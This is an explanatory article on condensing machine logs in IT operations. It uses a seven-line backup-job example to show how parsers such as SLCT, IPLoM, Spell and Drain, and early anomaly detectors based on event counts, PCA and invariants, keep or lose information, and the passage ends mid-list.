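# Log summarization and anomaly detection in IT operations: what condensing machine records keeps and loses

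## Why machine logs have to be condensed

A log is a text record that a computer program writes about its own activity while it runs. Web servers, operating systems, phone apps and supercomputers all produce logs, and engineers read them when something breaks. A large system writes far more log text than its engineers can read, so researchers have spent more than twenty years developing programs that shorten logs, at first by sorting repeated lines and picking out unusual ones, and more recently by having language models write summaries. This work belongs to AIOps, the use of machine learning to run and repair IT systems. In *A Survey on Automated Log Analysis for Reliability Engineering*, He, He and colleagues (2021) reviewed 158 papers on log analysis from 1997 to 2020 and dated the first papers on automated log parsing and anomaly detection to 2003. In *LLM4Log*, Ma, Yang and Chen (2026)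 counted 145 papers from 2020 to 2025 that apply language models to logs.

### Who writes log lines and who reads them

A log consists of log lines, each of them one timestamped message. He, He and Zhu (2020), in *Loghub*, which describes a public collection of log datasets, give an example from HDFS, the file system of the Hadoop data-processing software. The line opens with the time, the severity level INFO (routine news) and the name of a component. Free text follows:

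`Received block blk_3587508140051953248 of size 67108864 from /10.251.42.84`

Each log line comes from a logging statement in the source code, an instruction to print fixed wording with a few values filled in. In an example from Ma and colleagues, the statement `logger.warn("User not found: id={}", userId)` prints "User not found: id=U1024" when a lookup for user U1024 finds nothing. The fixed wording, with placeholders where the values go, is the line's template, which many papers call an event type. The values are its parameters. All lines from one logging statement share a template, so a program that prints a billion lines may have only a few hundred templates.

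Logging statements are common in code. *Detecting Large-Scale System Problems by Mining Console Logs* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2009) examined 22 widely used open-source systems and found that in most of them 1 to 5% of the lines of code were logging calls. Most of these calls seldom or never run, because the program reaches them only when something has failed. *Experience Mining Google's Production Console Logs*, a later paper by the same group, studied a storage system at Google. The system's source code held over 20,000 possible templates, of which a few hundred appeared in the log. Google's programmers were adding tens or even hundreds of new logging statements a month to each of four systems.

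Few rules govern how developers write log statements, so they mostly follow their own judgment, and severity levels are inconsistent as a result. Ma and colleagues note that one module may log an event as INFO while another logs the same event as WARN. Developers also tend to judge severity from inside their own module, so many lines marked ERROR or FATAL describe nothing serious for the system as a whole. Engineers still filter by level, so they miss messages whose level was set too low and see too many whose level was set too high.

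The person who needs to read a log is usually not the person who wrote the logging code. Xu and colleagues describe these readers as part integrator, part developer and part operator, who have to fix the problem but had no say in what the program logs. At Google, the same researchers found that hardly anyone but the original developer used the logs, because operators faced text too large to read and too irregular to process. Yet almost all of the 54 experienced developers in a Microsoft survey cited by He and colleagues agreed that logs are a primary source for diagnosing problems. The two findings are consistent if logs are valuable mainly to people who already know what the lines mean.

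Programmers read logs after a test fails. On-call engineers read them during an outage, under time pressure and with lines from many services mixed together, and again days later to write the incident report. According to Uber's engineering post *Modernizing Logging with CLP II*, developers who have found the line that records an error must then read the lines leading up to it to learn how and why the error occurred.

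At a shift handover, the incoming person also needs to know what to ignore. The *Human-system Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (2026) describes handovers in a particle-accelerator control room, where operators return after about 16 hours away. The outgoing shift tells them, among other things, which alarms colleagues are already handling. Without that information, an operator may try to act on a machine that someone has taken offline on purpose. These operators rely on logbooks that people write, not on machine logs, but condensing them takes similar work. *eLog analysis for accelerators* (2025) reports that operators at the SLAC accelerator laboratory spend significant time writing shift summaries by hand.

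### How large logs get

Around 2010, the Google storage system wrote over a billion lines a day, even though it logged only significant events such as errors and periodic background tasks. *Log-based Anomaly Detection with Deep Learning* (Le and Zhang, 2022) cites 120 to 200 million lines an hour for Alibaba's cloud systems. Someone reading one line a second, day and night, would need almost four years to read 120 million lines.

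Uber's logs in semi-structured formats alone can exceed 10 petabytes (10 million gigabytes) a day, and *μSlope* (Wang, Gibson and colleagues, 2024) reports that they were searchable for only a few days because of the cost of storing and analyzing them. *LogLite* (2025) gives 16 to 20 petabytes a day for the messaging service WeChat. The largest figure, hundreds of petabytes a day, comes from *DeLog* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study done with Volcano Engine, the cloud platform of TikTok's parent ByteDance. These figures can't be used to measure growth, since some cover a single system and others a whole company, but all of them are far more than people could read.

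Individual log entries have also grown longer. In four production logs from Volcano Engine, Yu and colleagues measured averages between 1,262 and 2,291 characters per entry, compared with 139 in the HDFS log that most research uses. At 1,500 characters per entry, one petabyte still holds more than 600 billion entries.

Compression makes logs take up less storage, but it doesn't reduce how much engineers have to read. Uber's *Reducing Logging Cost by Two Orders of Magnitude using CLP* reports that a specialized compressor shrank the company's logs 169-fold and kept them searchable, which matters when one data-processing cluster can write 200 terabytes on a busy day. The compressor is lossless, so an engineer who opens a file still gets every line. Some companies instead write fewer lines. *LogLite* cites one such method that cut daily volume from 19.8 petabytes to 12.0. That is still too much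 for people to read, and the lines that were never written can't be recovered.

### A backup job in seven lines

An invented log, short enough to check by eye, shows what a reader is up against. A program backs up a disk volume and prints these lines (timestamps left out):

```
Backup started for volume 7
Copied file a.db in 41 ms
Copied file b.db in 39 ms
Copied file c.db in 9120 ms
Copied file d.db in 40 ms
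WARN Retrying upload of usage statistics
Backup finished for volume 7
```

Normal runs print "Checksum verified for volume 7" just before the last line. This run did not, so nobody knows whether the copy is intact. The file c.db took more than nine seconds, while the files around it took about 40 milliseconds each, which may point to a failing disk. The warning is rare but harmless, because the program failed to send only some usage statistics that the backup does not depend on.

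An engineer in a hurry will search the log for "WARN" or "error", which returns only the harmless line. The search misses the slow copy because that line is worded normally and only its number is abnormal. A keyword search also can't find a line that the program never printed.

In real logs, failures can be hard to spot and normal behavior can look like an error. According to Xu and colleagues, when a write to a file fails silently, the only sign may be that the expected "closing file" message is missing. HDFS, meanwhile, prints a line with the word "Exception" whenever a client stops reading a block before the end. This is normal, but it has puzzled many users on the Hadoop mailing list.

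### Grouping, flagging and summarizing

One of three ways software can shorten such a log is by grouping repeated lines. It splits each line into a template and parameters, a step called log parsing, and then shows each template once with a count. The four "Copied file" lines become a single entry, and the 9120 disappears unless the program still shows the parameters somewhere.

An anomaly detector condenses a log by flagging lines, or groups of lines, that appear to depart from normal behavior. A supervised detector learns from examples that people have labeled as normal or faulty, a semi-supervised one from normal examples only, and an unsupervised one from unlabeled data. The reader sees the flagged part and has to trust that the detector was right not to flag the rest.

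Software can also summarize the log. The summary can be extractive, made up of lines or templates selected from the log, or abstractive, made up of new sentences such as "Volume 7 was backed up without a checksum; one file copied slowly." If that sentence is true, it would help the engineer more than any search.

Flagging anomalies requires deciding which unit of the log to judge. Often the sensible unit is the session, which is all the log lines that belong to one task or object, such as the seven lines of the backup job. Programs can assemble sessions only when the lines include an identifier, such as a job number. When they don't, researchers divide the log into windows that each cover a fixed duration or a fixed number of lines and may overlap. Every line of the backup log is normal by itself, so a detector can find the missing checksum only if it examines the whole run. If a window ended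 after the fourth line, it would contain no checksum whether the run was healthy or faulty.

### Why rare faults make for many false alarms

Researchers score detectors mainly by two numbers. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real anomalies, and recall is the share of real anomalies that the detector flags. With TP for true alarms, FP for false alarms and FN for missed anomalies:

- precision = TP / (TP + FP)
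- recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It is low if either of them is low, so a detector cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything.

Suppose a system runs 1,000,000 sessions, of which 1,000 are faulty. A detector with 95% recall and a false-alarm rate of 1% catches 950 of the faulty sessions and wrongly flags 9,990 of the 999,000 healthy ones. Of the 10,940 flagged sessions, 950 are faulty, so precision is about 9% and F1 is about 0.16. An engineer working through the alarms will open between ten and eleven healthy sessions for each faulty one.

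The same detector classifies 99% of all sessions correctly, but one that never raised an alarm would score 99.9%. To make half of the first detector's alarms real at the same recall, its builders would have to reduce the false-alarm rate to below one in a thousand. This is because faults are rare, and a detector with the same error rates looks far better on data where they are common.

### Four public datasets

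How common they are in the test data therefore matters a lot. For privacy reasons, companies seldom release their logs, and most published scores are based on a few old public datasets, whose flaws were slow to emerge. Four of these datasets recur throughout the literature.

| Dataset | System | Full log | Anomalies in the version that Le and Zhang tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDFS | Hadoop on 203 rented cloud machines | 11.2 million lines, 38.7 hours | 16,838 of 575,061 blocks (2.9%) |
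| BGL | Blue Gene/L supercomputer, Lawrence Livermore | 4.7 million lines, 215 days | 348,460 of 4.7 million lines (7.3%) |
| Thunderbird | Supercomputer, Sandia | 211 million lines, 244 days | 4,934 of 10 million lines (0.05%) |
| Spirit | Supercomputer, Sandia | Over 172 million anomalous lines alone | 764,500 of the first 5 million lines (15.3%) |

HDFS comes from the 2009 experiment by Xu and colleagues, who ran sample jobs on a Hadoop cluster for 48 hours and collected 24 million lines. About half of these named a block, the unit in which HDFS stores data, and all the lines about one block make a session. The researchers labeled the blocks by hand after studying the HDFS code and consulting Hadoop experts. They could label over half a million blocks because so many were identical: counting how often each template occurred per block gave only 680 distinct patterns. The cluster suffered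 no catastrophic failure in those two days, and most of the anomalies affected only performance. (The original paper has 575,139 blocks and 16,916 anomalies. The public version is short by 78 of each.)

The other three belong to a set of five supercomputer logs from 2004 to 2006, which Adam Oliner and Jon Stearley collected and the computing association USENIX hosts. Their labels apply to single lines. Each line starts with a tag giving the category of alert, or a dash if the line is not an alert. USENIX's *The LANL data* notes that such tags suit research on detecting alerts better than research on failures, because they mark messages and do not record which machines went down.

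Thunderbird's share of anomalous lines in the table is 0.05%, calculated from the two counts; the 0.49% that Le and Zhang print is a mistake. Thunderbird's lines carry no session identifier, so researchers divide the log into windows and count a window as anomalous if it contains at least one anomalous line. The share of anomalies that a detector encounters therefore depends on the window size. The 4,934 anomalous lines fall into 843 of 99,593 windows (0.8%) when each window has 100 lines, and into 48 of 209 (23%) when each covers one hour. The imaginary detector with 95% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate would have a precision of about 45% on the 100-line windows and 97% on the one-hour windows.

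## Grouping repeated lines: log parsing from 2003 to 2019

For years, engineers sorted log lines with regular expressions, formal descriptions of text patterns. One might match "Copied file", then any name, then "in", any number and "ms". Monitoring programs of the early 2000s, such as Swatch and SEC, compared each new line with a list of patterns and took some action when one matched. Vaarandi (2003), in *A Data Clustering Algorithm for Mining Patterns From Event Logs*, pointed out that experts can write patterns only for faults they already know about, so these programs miss lines about new kinds of fault.

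The lists are also hard to keep up to date. Zhu, He and colleagues (2018), in *Tools and Benchmarks for Automated Log Parsing*, counted over 76,000 templates in one Android log. They described a Huawei product that writes terabytes of logs a day. Its engineers began with regular expressions for the events that interested them but never managed to cover every type of line, and developers kept changing the log formats.

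Xu and colleagues got around this in 2009 by extracting templates from the source code, but operators often run software whose source code they don't have. Most researchers therefore tried to recover templates from the log lines alone. This requires a program to infer which words are fixed, and it can over-merge, putting lines from different logging statements into one group, or over-split, spreading the lines of one statement over several groups.

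### Frequent words: SLCT

Vaarandi's program SLCT (Simple Logfile Clustering Tool) relies on the fact that a few words in a log are common and most are rare. A mail server's log of 7.7 million lines contained 1.7 million different words, about half of which appeared once. Only 3,091 words appeared at least once per 10,000 lines. The frequent words also tended to occur together, because they came from the fixed wording of the same logging statements.

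The user of SLCT chooses a number N, the support threshold. The program first reads the log and counts each word together with its position in the line, keeping the pairs that occur at least N times. It then reads the log again and reduces each line to its frequent words. Every combination that at least N lines share becomes a template, such as "Password authentication for * accepted", where the asterisk stands for a parameter. The remaining lines are outliers, which Vaarandi considered worth a closer look because a rare line may come from an unknown fault.

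SLCT's output on the seven-line backup log depends heavily on N. With N = 3, SLCT finds the template "Copied file \* in \* ms" and leaves the other three lines as outliers. With N = 2, the words "Backup", "for", "volume" and "7" also become frequent. "Started" and "finished" each occur only once, so SLCT treats them as parameter values and merges the start and end of the job into one template, "Backup \* for volume 7".

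On a large log, a low threshold also causes the opposite error. The address of a busy server may occur often enough to count as fixed wording, and SLCT then gives that server its own template. A high threshold avoids this but leaves more rare events without a template.

### Repeated splitting: IPLoM

Makanju, Zincir-Heywood and Milios designed IPLoM to find templates however rarely they occur (*Clustering Event Logs Using Iterative Partitioning*, 2009). The program starts with the whole log as one group and splits it in three rounds.

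It first groups lines by word count, assuming that lines from one logging statement usually have the same length. Within each group, it finds the word position with the fewest different values, which probably holds fixed wording, and splits the group by those values. In the third round, it looks for words in two positions that always occur together. If every line with "Failed" as its second word has "on:" as its third, and vice versa, those lines become a group.

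One word often appears with several others. IPLoM classifies the varying words as parameters or fixed wording by comparing the number of different words with the number of lines. Finally, it writes a template for each group, keeping every position that has a single value and putting an asterisk in the rest.

Makanju and colleagues compared the results with templates that support staff at Dalhousie University had written by hand for seven log files. IPLoM reached an average F1 of 78%, and SLCT came second with 10%. The gap is probably so wide because this test scored lists of templates, in which a rare template counts as much as a common one, and SLCT misses most rare ones. The gap was much smaller when Zhu and colleagues later scored the same two programs by the share of lines they grouped correctly.

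IPLoM also merges the first and last lines of the backup log. Both have five words, and the first position has only one value, "Backup", so the second round leaves them together. The third round skips any group in which a large enough share of positions has a single value. The IPLoM paper recommends a threshold between 0.3 and 0.6, and in this group the share is four positions out of five.

### Matching lines as they arrive: Spell

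SLCT and IPLoM need the complete log before they can start, which is a drawback for operators who want to notice a fault while it is happening. Du and Li's *Spell* (2016) describes a parser that handles each line as it arrives and keeps a growing list of templates.

Spell compares a new line with a stored template by finding their longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order, though not necessarily adjacent. If this series contains at least half the words of the new line, the line joins that template, and an asterisk replaces whatever differs. For example, "Command Failed on: node-127" and "Command Failed on: node-235 node-236" give "Command Failed on: *". IPLoM would have separated these two lines in its first round because they differ in length.

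The comparison is slow because its running time grows with the product of the two lengths. Spell therefore first checks whether the line contains all the fixed words of a known template, using a tree in which templates that start with the same words share a branch. In Du and Li's tests, over 99.9% of new lines fitted a template Spell already had, so it seldom needed the slow comparison.

The half-length rule assumes that parameters rarely make up most of a line. It cannot separate different events with similar wording. Spell merges "Backup finished for volume 7" with "Backup started for volume 7" because they share four of their five words.

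### How Drain sorts a line

He, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *Drain*, kept Spell's line-by-line approach and made it faster. Their parser, Drain, sorts lines through a tree with a fixed number of levels, so that it has to compare each line with only a few templates:

1. **Mask obvious values.** The user supplies a few simple regular expressions for things like IP addresses, and Drain blanks out whatever they match. None of the five logs in the 2017 test needed more than two of these expressions.
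2. **Branch on length.** The line goes to the branch for its number of words.
3. **Branch on leading words.** Drain follows the first word, or the first few, because lines usually open with fixed wording. Any word that contains a digit goes to a catch-all branch, so lines like "120 bytes received" don't create a new branch for every number. A second limit, which the authors set at 100 branches per node, sends further new words to the catch-all as well.
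4. **Compare.** At the end of the path is a short list of templates. Drain compares the line with each of them, position by position, and picks the most similar.
5. **Join or start a group.** If the similarity reaches a threshold, the line joins that group, and an asterisk replaces each word that differs. Otherwise the line starts a new group and serves as its first template.

The similarity is a simple share:

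similarity = (positions where line and template have the same word) / (words in the line)

The user sets both the threshold and the number of leading words. In the 2017 test, the thresholds ranged from 0.3 to 0.5. Drain branched on the first word for three of the logs and on the first two words for the other two. Drain3, a widely available implementation, has a default threshold of 0.4.

A position that already holds an asterisk doesn't count as a match, so lines made up mostly of parameters score low. Makanju and colleagues give the example "Fan speeds 3552 3552 3391 4245 3515 3497", in which only two of the eight words are fixed. If two such lines had no number in common at the same position, their similarity would be 0.25, and Drain would start a new group for each. Masking the numbers before grouping prevents this.

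### Drain on the backup log

The table follows the seven backup lines through Drain with a threshold of 0.4, branching on the first word only and masking nothing.

| Line | Branch | Similarity to stored template | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup started for volume 7 | 5 words, "Backup" | No template yet | New group |
| Copied file a.db in 41 ms | 6 words, "Copied" | No template yet | New group |
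| Copied file b.db in 39 ms | 6 words, "Copied" | 4 of 6 (0.67) | Joins; template becomes "Copied file \* in \* ms" |
| Copied file c.db in 9120 ms | 6 words, "Copied" | 4 of 6 (0.67) | Joins |
| Copied file d.db in 40 ms | 6 words, "Copied" | 4 of 6 (0.67) | Joins |
| WARN Retrying upload of usage statistics | 6 words, "WARN" | No template yet | New group |
| Backup finished for volume 7 | 5 words, "Backup" | 4 of 5 (0.80) | Joins; template becomes "Backup * for volume 7" |

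The last line ends up in the wrong group. An engineer would see "Backup * for volume 7" with a count of 2, and would see the same entry if the job had started twice and never finished.

Raising the threshold doesn't help, because the two different events resemble each other more closely than two instances of the same event do. The threshold would have to be above 0.80 to keep the "started" and "finished" lines apart, but no higher than 0.67 to keep the lines about copied files together.

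Branching on the second word as well solves the problem here, because "Backup started" and "Backup finished" then go down different branches, while all four copy lines still follow "Copied" and "file". But in a log with lines such as "User alice logged in", where the second word is a parameter, the same setting would make Drain create a separate template for each user until it reached the limit on branches. Alternatively, the user can mask file names and numbers. The four copy lines then become identical, and a threshold of 0.9 separates the groups correctly. But someone has to write the masks, which brings back a little of the manual work that parsers were meant to replace.

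### What the condensed log leaves out

With correct templates, the backup log shrinks to four entries:

```
1 x  Backup started for volume *
4 x  Copied file * in * ms
1 x  WARN Retrying upload of usage statistics
1 x  Backup finished for volume *
```

(Drain itself would print "volume 7" until it processed a line with a different volume number, because 7 is the only one in this log.) If the job had copied 40,000 files, the list would still have four entries, and the harmless warning would be just as easy to find.

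The 9120 milliseconds, however, are now one of eight values that two asterisks stand for. The list also doesn't show the order of events, so an engineer can't tell whether the warning came before or after the slow copy, or even whether the program reported the backup as finished before it had copied the last file. An engineer would notice the missing checksum only by remembering that a healthy run has five entries.

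Parsing keeps this information. The toolkit that Zhu and colleagues released writes two files, one with every line in structured form and one with the templates and their counts. The slow copy is still in the first file, but someone who has only the second file has no particular reason to look for it.

A parser can lose information even when it makes no mistake. Zhu and colleagues give the example of "DB connection ok" and "DB connection error". If a single logging statement prints both, with the last word as a parameter, then "DB connection *" is the correct template, but the asterisk replaces the word that shows whether the database works. The parsers they tested couldn't distinguish such state words from ordinary parameters like file names.

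### How much parsing errors matter

In the 2017 test, Drain's developers scored parsers by checking whether pairs of lines with the same template ended up in the same group. Drain scored 0.99 on three of the five logs, including HDFS and BGL. It had the highest score on four and was just behind Spell on the fifth, the log of a small program called Proxifier. It parsed the whole BGL log in just under two minutes, while Spell took about seven and a half.

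The developers then ran the anomaly detector from the 2009 study by Xu and colleagues on the HDFS log as parsed by different programs. For comparison, they also ran it on a perfectly parsed version.

| Parser | Parsing accuracy | Real anomalies found, of 16,838 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHISO | 0.93 | 11,143 | 1,907 |
| Spell | 0.87 | 10,674 | 275 |
| Drain | 0.99 | 10,720 | 278 |
| Perfect parsing | 1.00 | 11,195 | 278 |

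SHISO, an earlier line-by-line parser, was more accurate than Spell but led to about seven times as many false alarms. The detector also found more of the real anomalies with SHISO than with Spell or Drain. A parser's accuracy on this log therefore poorly predicted how well the detector would work with it. The effect on the detector depends on which templates the parser gets wrong, which a single accuracy score doesn't show.

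### The 2019 benchmark

By 2019, researchers had published more than a dozen parsers, many tested on different logs. For a conference paper that year, Zhu and colleagues ran 13 parsers on logs from 16 systems, ranging from supercomputers to a phone's health app. They drew 2,000 lines at random from each log and labeled the templates by hand.

Under their strict measure, a line counts as correct only if the parser's group for it contains exactly the same lines as the true group. In their example, three lines belong to events E1, E2 and E2, and a parser puts each line in its own group. Only the first line is correct, so the accuracy is one third.

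On the backup log, Drain merges "started" and "finished", which makes two of seven lines wrong and gives an accuracy of 0.71. With a threshold of 0.9 and no masks, Drain would put each copied file in a separate group, and accuracy would fall to 0.43. An engineer would probably still prefer the second result, which is a few entries longer but shows that the backup finished. Because the measure counts lines, a mistake on a common template lowers accuracy far more than one on a rare template, whatever the lines mean.

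These are the scores of the four parsers described above on seven of the logs, with their averages over all 16:

| Log | Templates in the sample | SLCT | IPLoM | Spell | Drain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDFS | 14 | 0.545 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| BGL | 120 | 0.573 | 0.939 | 0.787 | 0.963 |
| Thunderbird | 149 | 0.882 | 0.663 | 0.844 | 0.955 |
| Windows | 50 | 0.697 | 0.567 | 0.989 | 0.997 |
| Mac | 341 | 0.558 | 0.673 | 0.757 | 0.787 |
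| Linux | 118 | 0.297 | 0.672 | 0.605 | 0.690 |
| Proxifier | 8 | 0.518 | 0.515 | 0.527 | 0.527 |
| Average of 16 logs | | 0.637 | 0.777 | 0.751 | 0.865 |

Drain had the highest average, varied least between logs, and scored above 0.9 on nine of the 16. IPLoM came second. AEL, a 2008 parser that also uses rules of thumb about log lines, came third with 0.754, just ahead of Spell. General-purpose clustering did worse overall, and LogSig came last at 0.482. Zhu and colleagues concluded that a parser should use the particular features of log lines, as Drain does with their length and leading words.

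No parser did well everywhere. Proxifier's sample has only eight templates, yet Drain grouped barely half of its lines correctly, while LogSig scored 0.967. With so few templates, one mistake on a common template can make hundreds of lines count as wrong. Drain had scored 0.86 on Proxifier in the 2017 test, which used the less strict measure based on pairs.

The scores are also close to a best case, because the researchers tuned every parser on each log and reported its best result. Operators usually can't do this, since they have no labeled sample to tune on. When Zhu and colleagues kept the settings from the small samples and ran the six strongest parsers on up to a gigabyte of log, accuracy fell or fluctuated for all six, though Drain remained comparatively stable. Accuracy fell most on Android, whose sample contains 166 of the full log's tens of thousands of templates.

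All four of Drain's developers also co-authored the benchmark. They released the data and code, so others could check the result. Beck, Landauer and colleagues (2025) note in *System Log Parsing with Large Language Models* that later researchers corrected the labels.

### Why Drain became the default

Speed was an important difference between parsers. Drain and IPLoM parsed a gigabyte of log within tens of minutes, and their running time grew in proportion to log size. Two other parsers, LenMa and MoLFI, couldn't finish a gigabyte of BGL or Android lines in six hours. IPLoM needs the whole log in memory, whereas Drain reads one line at a time. Drain was also open source, and in *A Directed Acyclic Graph Approach to Online Log Parsing* (2018) its developers presented a version that users could run without choosing any settings in advance.

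Huawei's engineers replaced their regular expressions with Drain after comparing it with the other parsers. They adapted it to their product, which had over ten thousand templates. They reused some of their old expressions as masks and removed duplicate lines before parsing. They also parsed lines separately by severity level and component, because lines that differ in either always come from different logging statements. This prevents one kind of over-merging and lets many machines parse in parallel. After more than a year in production, Drain's accuracy on this product was above 90%.

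Because Drain branches on line length, it still spreads lines from one logging statement over several groups when the statement prints a list of varying length. The 2019 measure is also limited because it checks only the groups, not the wording of the templates. On larger logs, *Optimized Log Parsing with Syntactic Modifications* (Enan and Uddin, 2025) found that Drain put about 80% of lines in the right group but gave only about 40% exactly the right template.

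Drain is still widely used, often alongside language models. In *DeepParse*, Shetaia and Kauffman (2026) use a language model to write the masks once, from a small sample of lines, and leave the parsing to Drain. *MicroRCA-Agent* (2025) describes a fault-diagnosis system that runs Drain before its language model processes the logs, and merges all lines with the same template into one entry. Such a system would probably drop a value like the 9120 milliseconds before the log reached the model.

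## Counting and clustering: the first automatic detectors, 2009 to 2016

An engineer who reads a list of template counts has to compare it with a healthy run from memory. In 2009, Xu and colleagues used a program to make this comparison for every session in a log and flag the sessions that looked different. Most detectors in the following years also started from template counts.

### Counting events per session

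The program must first determine which lines belong together. Xu and colleagues had it search the parameters for identifiers. An identifier had to appear in at least a fifth of all lines, take many different values and occur in at least five templates. In the HDFS log, only the block number met all three criteria.

The program then counts how often each template occurs in each session. The result is a count vector, a list of numbers with one position per template. With the backup events in the order started, copied, checksum verified, retry, finished, the vectors are:

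- healthy run: (1, 4, 1, 0, 1)
- this run: (1, 4, 0, 1, 1)

The missing checksum now shows up as a zero. These counts, like the list of templates, omit the 9120 milliseconds and the order of the lines, so no detector that works on them can find the slow copy. Xu and colleagues accepted losing the order because the clocks of many machines are never perfectly synchronized, which makes the order of their lines unreliable.

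They did keep parameters with only a few possible values, such as a transaction's state, in a second kind of vector that counted each value per time window. The researchers tested this on Darkstar, a server for online games, by halving its computing power for 400 seconds. The ratio of aborting to committing transactions rose from about 1:2000 to about 1:2. Searching for "ABORTING" would not have helped, because Darkstar aborts some transactions in normal operation. Counting values recovers state words like "ok" and "error", which are lost when messages are reduced to "DB connection *", but it doesn't work for durations, which can take any value.

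### The normal subspace and the residual

The HDFS log produced one count vector per block, each with 29 positions. Many of these counts rise and fall together, because a program that follows its usual path prints its lines in the usual combinations. Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard statistical method, finds the few directions in which a set of vectors varies most. Xu and colleagues kept as many directions as they needed to account for 95% of the variation, which for HDFS was four. These directions span the normal subspace. Whatever part of a vector lies outside it is the residual, and a large residual triggers an alarm:

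residual = (I − PPᵀ) y

alarm if ‖residual‖² > Q

Here y is the session's count vector, the columns of P are the directions that PCA kept, and I is the identity matrix. The program computes the threshold Q from the data. If the counts followed a bell-shaped distribution, at most one healthy session in a thousand would exceed Q.

Suppose that 49 earlier backups were healthy, printed no retry and differed only in how many files they copied. PCA measures how each run differs from the average run, and here the only direction of variation is the number of copied files. A backup of 400 files is far from average but has a residual of zero. The faulty run has the residual (0, 0, −1, 1, 0), with a squared length of 2, and triggers an alarm. The harmless retry contributes half of that 2, but the engineer sees only the total.

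### Rare lines and missing lines

Before applying PCA, Xu and colleagues multiplied each count by a weight borrowed from text search:

weight = log(number of sessions / number of sessions that contain the template)

A template that occurs in every session gets a weight of zero, and a rare one gets a high weight. On the HDFS log, the detector with these weights found 16,808 of the 16,916 anomalies and raised 1,746 false alarms, for a recall of 99% and a precision of 91%. Without the weights, it found 10,217 anomalies and raised about as many false alarms.

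Most of the gain came from detecting one bug. After deleting a surplus copy of a block, HDFS sometimes failed to update its records, so it went on counting a copy that no longer existed. Hadoop's developers confirmed the bug, which had gone unnoticed for a long time because no single error message pointed to it. The detector flagged all 4,297 affected blocks when it used the weights and 475 when it didn't.

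The false alarms came from rare but healthy events. About 80% came from HDFS moving blocks in the background, and the rest from job files that HDFS deliberately copies ten times instead of the usual three. Xu and colleagues saw no way to remove such alarms without an expert's knowledge of the system.

With logarithms to base 2, the same weight serves as a rarity score in bits. If the retry occurs in one backup run out of fifty, it scores log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits. A tool that highlights the rarest lines will therefore put the harmless warning at the top. The checksum line, which occurs in the other 49 runs, scores 0.03 bits, and the weighted vectors become:

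- healthy run: (0, 0, 0.03, 0, 0)
- this run: (0, 0, 0, 5.6, 0)

If the detector flagged this run, it would be almost entirely because of the retry. If the program had skipped the checksum and printed no retry, the vector would have differed from a healthy one by only 0.03, and the detector would probably have missed the fault. A tool that scores individual lines can't highlight a missing event, because there is no line to score.

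### A decision tree for operators

PCA measures how far a session is from normal but doesn't identify what is wrong with it. To explain the detector's results on HDFS, Xu and colleagues trained a decision tree, a series of simple questions about the counts, to reproduce them. The tree summarizes 24 million log lines on one page. It first checks whether HDFS updated its map of block locations more than three times for a block and, if so, labels the block abnormal. It then checks whether machines reported receiving the block two times or fewer, which points to a failed write. The deletion bug appears at the third level.

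Because the researchers trained the tree on the detector's output, the tree also reproduces the detector's mistakes. Its first test flags blocks with a copy that HDFS deleted immediately, which are real anomalies, but it also flags the healthy blocks that HDFS was moving in the background, and an operator who has only the tree can't tell the two apart.

### Equations between counts

A year later, Lou, Fu and colleagues, in *Mining Invariants from Console Logs for System Problem Detection*, replaced the distance with rules that an engineer can read. Their rules, called invariants, are equations between counts that hold whatever the workload. For example, a program normally closes every file it opens, so the number of "open file" lines equals the number of "close file" lines. In general form:

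a₀ + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₘxₘ = 0

Each x is the count of one template in a session, and each coefficient a is a whole number, usually zero. The program tries equations with one nonzero coefficient, then two, and so on up to five. It keeps an equation if more than 98% of past sessions satisfy it. The threshold is below 100% because any real log contains some faulty sessions.

For the backup job, the program would learn that starts, checksums and finishes occur in equal numbers. This run breaks that rule because it has one start, one finish and no checksum. From the broken rule, the engineer can tell that the job ran to the end without verifying the copy.

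The retry breaks no rule as long as it occurs in at least 2% of past runs. If it is rarer, "number of retries = 0" could pass the test as an invariant, and the harmless line would trigger an alarm. Coincidences can pass the test too. If every past backup copied four files, the program could accept "number of copies = 4 × number of starts" as an invariant and would then flag the first run with a fifth file.

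Rules that still hold can also help with diagnosis. Hadoop runs each task in a process called a JVM. In one fault that Lou and colleagues describe, more JVMs started than exited, but every JVM that started had received a task. Those that didn't exit must therefore have hung after they were given work.

Lou and colleagues ran Hadoop on 16 machines while other programs competed for processor time, memory and network capacity. Their program mined 67 invariants from about 24 million log lines. The researchers checked the invariants against Hadoop's source code and found that all 67 described real relationships in Hadoop. They also built their own version of the PCA detector and ran it on the same log.

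| | Invariants | PCA |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with real problems flagged | 2,890 | 1,759 |
| False alarms | 2,555 | 1,463 |
| Share of alarms that were real | 53% | 55% |

The table adds up the paper's counts for each type of problem. Both detectors found the same ten types, but PCA missed many instances. Lou and colleagues attribute this to the weights PCA gives to log messages. In one fault, Hadoop printed "Removed completed task" twice for the same task, but PCA gave that line almost no weight because nearly every session contains it. On CloudDB, a storage service inside Microsoft, the invariants exposed 67 failures to close a channel, and PCA found two of them.

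Invariants raised more false alarms than PCA, but of only two types. One type arose because Hadoop sometimes runs a task twice and kills the slower copy, and the other because its short setup and cleanup tasks print the same lines as ordinary tasks. PCA's false alarms were of more than four types. Lou and colleagues argue that the number of types matters more than the number of alarms, because an operator can mark one alarm as harmless and let the tool suppress others of the same type. This works only if no real fault produces the same pattern as the suppressed alarms.

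### One representative per cluster

Both detectors judge each session separately, so a fault that affects a thousand sessions can raise a thousand alarms. *Log Clustering based Problem Identification for Online Service Systems* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) addresses this with LogCluster, a tool that groups similar sessions and shows engineers one representative from each cluster. It also keeps a knowledge base of earlier clusters and leaves out those that engineers have already examined. Lin and colleagues tested it on two Hadoop applications and two large Microsoft services, and report that it significantly reduced the number of logs engineers had to read. Microsoft then used it to maintain many of its online services.

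Rosenberg and Moonen (2020), in *Improving Problem Identification via Automated Log Clustering using Dimensionality Reduction*, rebuilt the clustering part and tried it at Cisco, on logs from automated software tests. It works in four steps:

1. **Count.** Each log becomes a count vector.
2. **Weight.** Half of an event's weight depends on its rarity. The other half is 1 if the event occurs only in failed runs, and 0 otherwise.
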